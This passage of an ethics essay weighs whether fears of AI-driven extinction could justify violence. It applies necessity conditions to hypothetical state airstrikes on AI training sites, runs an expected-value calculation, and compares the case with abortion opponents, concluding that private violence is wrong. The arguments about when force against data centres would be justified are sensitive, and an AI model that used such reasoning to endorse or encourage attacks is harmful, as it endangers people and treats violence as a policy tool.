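But a threat that was reasonable to make may be wrong to carry out. If someone did defy the ban, a strike would have to be necessary at that moment. The governments involved would need good evidence that the site existed and was doing what they feared, which the United States lacked about Iraq's weapons in 2003. They would have to use inspections, trade penalties or a cut in the supply of chips instead if any of these would protect people nearly as well. If they had to strike, they would have to choose the time and weapon that would kill the fewest people, and warn those inside unless a warning would let the operators move the chips.

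Suppose a strike on an AI training site carries a 1 per cent risk of a nuclear war that would kill 50 million people, which is 500,000 deaths on average. Another month of talks has a 40 per cent chance of closing the site peacefully, which would avoid 200,000 of those expected deaths. With eight billion lives at stake, the month of talks is worth it only if it adds less than about one in 40,000 to the risk of extinction. It almost certainly adds less than that if the site is two years from being able to train anything dangerous, but the talks could be a terrible mistake if the site might be ready next week.

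The threshold is so low that a government could easily persuade itself that it had no time to talk. So necessity also requires states to prepare long before a crisis, by agreeing on inspections and on what would count as a violation. Yudkowsky adds that threats should be stated plainly because wars have started when one side didn't believe the other would fight. Governments that left their threat vague and then had to carry it out would be a little like the man who destroyed his taser, since a clear threat might have made force unnecessary.

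Someone who applies these requirements to both private attacks and government airstrikes has no double standard, but someone who would let governments bomb first and look for alternatives later does. An airstrike would also be preventive force, often against a country that never signed the treaty, and many lawyers would consider it illegal. Supporters of a treaty can reasonably think that private attacks are plainly wrong and still be unsure whether an airstrike would ever be right.

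### The comparison with abortion

Millions of people believe that abortion kills an innocent person, and nearly all of them reject violence against doctors who perform it. On their view, abortion kills tens of millions of people worldwide every year. Paul Hill and Scott Roeder, whose pleas American courts rejected, were rare exceptions. The inconsistency argument would apply almost unchanged to the peaceful majority, and some critics do say that their restraint proves they don't really regard a fetus as a person.

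Philosophers have discussed this kind of accusation of inconsistency at length. In *Prolife Hypocrisy* (2021), Nicholas Colgrove, Bruce Blackshaw and Daniel Rodger object that critics of abortion opponents tend to pick out one belief, decide what it commits those opponents to doing, and ignore everything else they believe. The argument that people who fear extinction from AI should support violence has the same flaw, because it ignores their other beliefs.

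The comparison is most useful for testing the replies, because some of them work less well for abortion. Yudkowsky notes that opponents of abortion can count a state ban as a solid achievement if it leads to a thousand fewer abortions each year. Partial success matters to them in a way that shutting down 5 per cent of AI research does not matter to him. A patient may go to another doctor, but an opponent of abortion can't reject violence just by saying that most abortions would still happen.

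The necessity condition is also harder to apply to abortion than to AI. On the standard view, it compares ways of saving particular victims. A law that passes in five years won't save a fetus whose mother has an abortion scheduled for tomorrow, and attempts to persuade or support her may fail. With AI, a law that passes next year could still protect the people an attacker would claim to be defending, because the catastrophe hasn't happened yet.

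Opponents of abortion have other good reasons to reject violence. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *A Defense of Abortion* (1971) that a woman may be entitled to refuse the use of her body even to someone with a full right to life. If Thomson is right, a doctor who helps her isn't liable to harm, even if the fetus is a person. Most opponents of abortion disagree with Thomson, but they can still accept that the doctor sincerely and reasonably believes he is treating a patient. That makes him more like the innocent homeowner than the gunman. They can also say that people who disagree this deeply about who counts as a person need a common procedure for settling the law, and that nobody may replace it with private killing.

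People who regard a fetus as a child but reject violence could also appeal to Oberman's wider version of necessity. If the aim that matters is saving lives, and some charities can save a life for a few thousand dollars, they have no need to kill anyone.

If people who believe that abortion is killing can consistently reject violence, people who fear AI can do so more easily. They can give the same reasons about liability and authority, and they have stronger arguments from futility and necessity. Those who predict extinction within a few years may find it harder to be patient with people who disagree, because they expect events to prove them right, whereas the dispute about abortion is mainly moral and no future event will settle it. But they also have more to gain from persuading their opponents, who already agree that human extinction would be terrible, and new evidence about what AI systems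 can do could change their opponents' minds.
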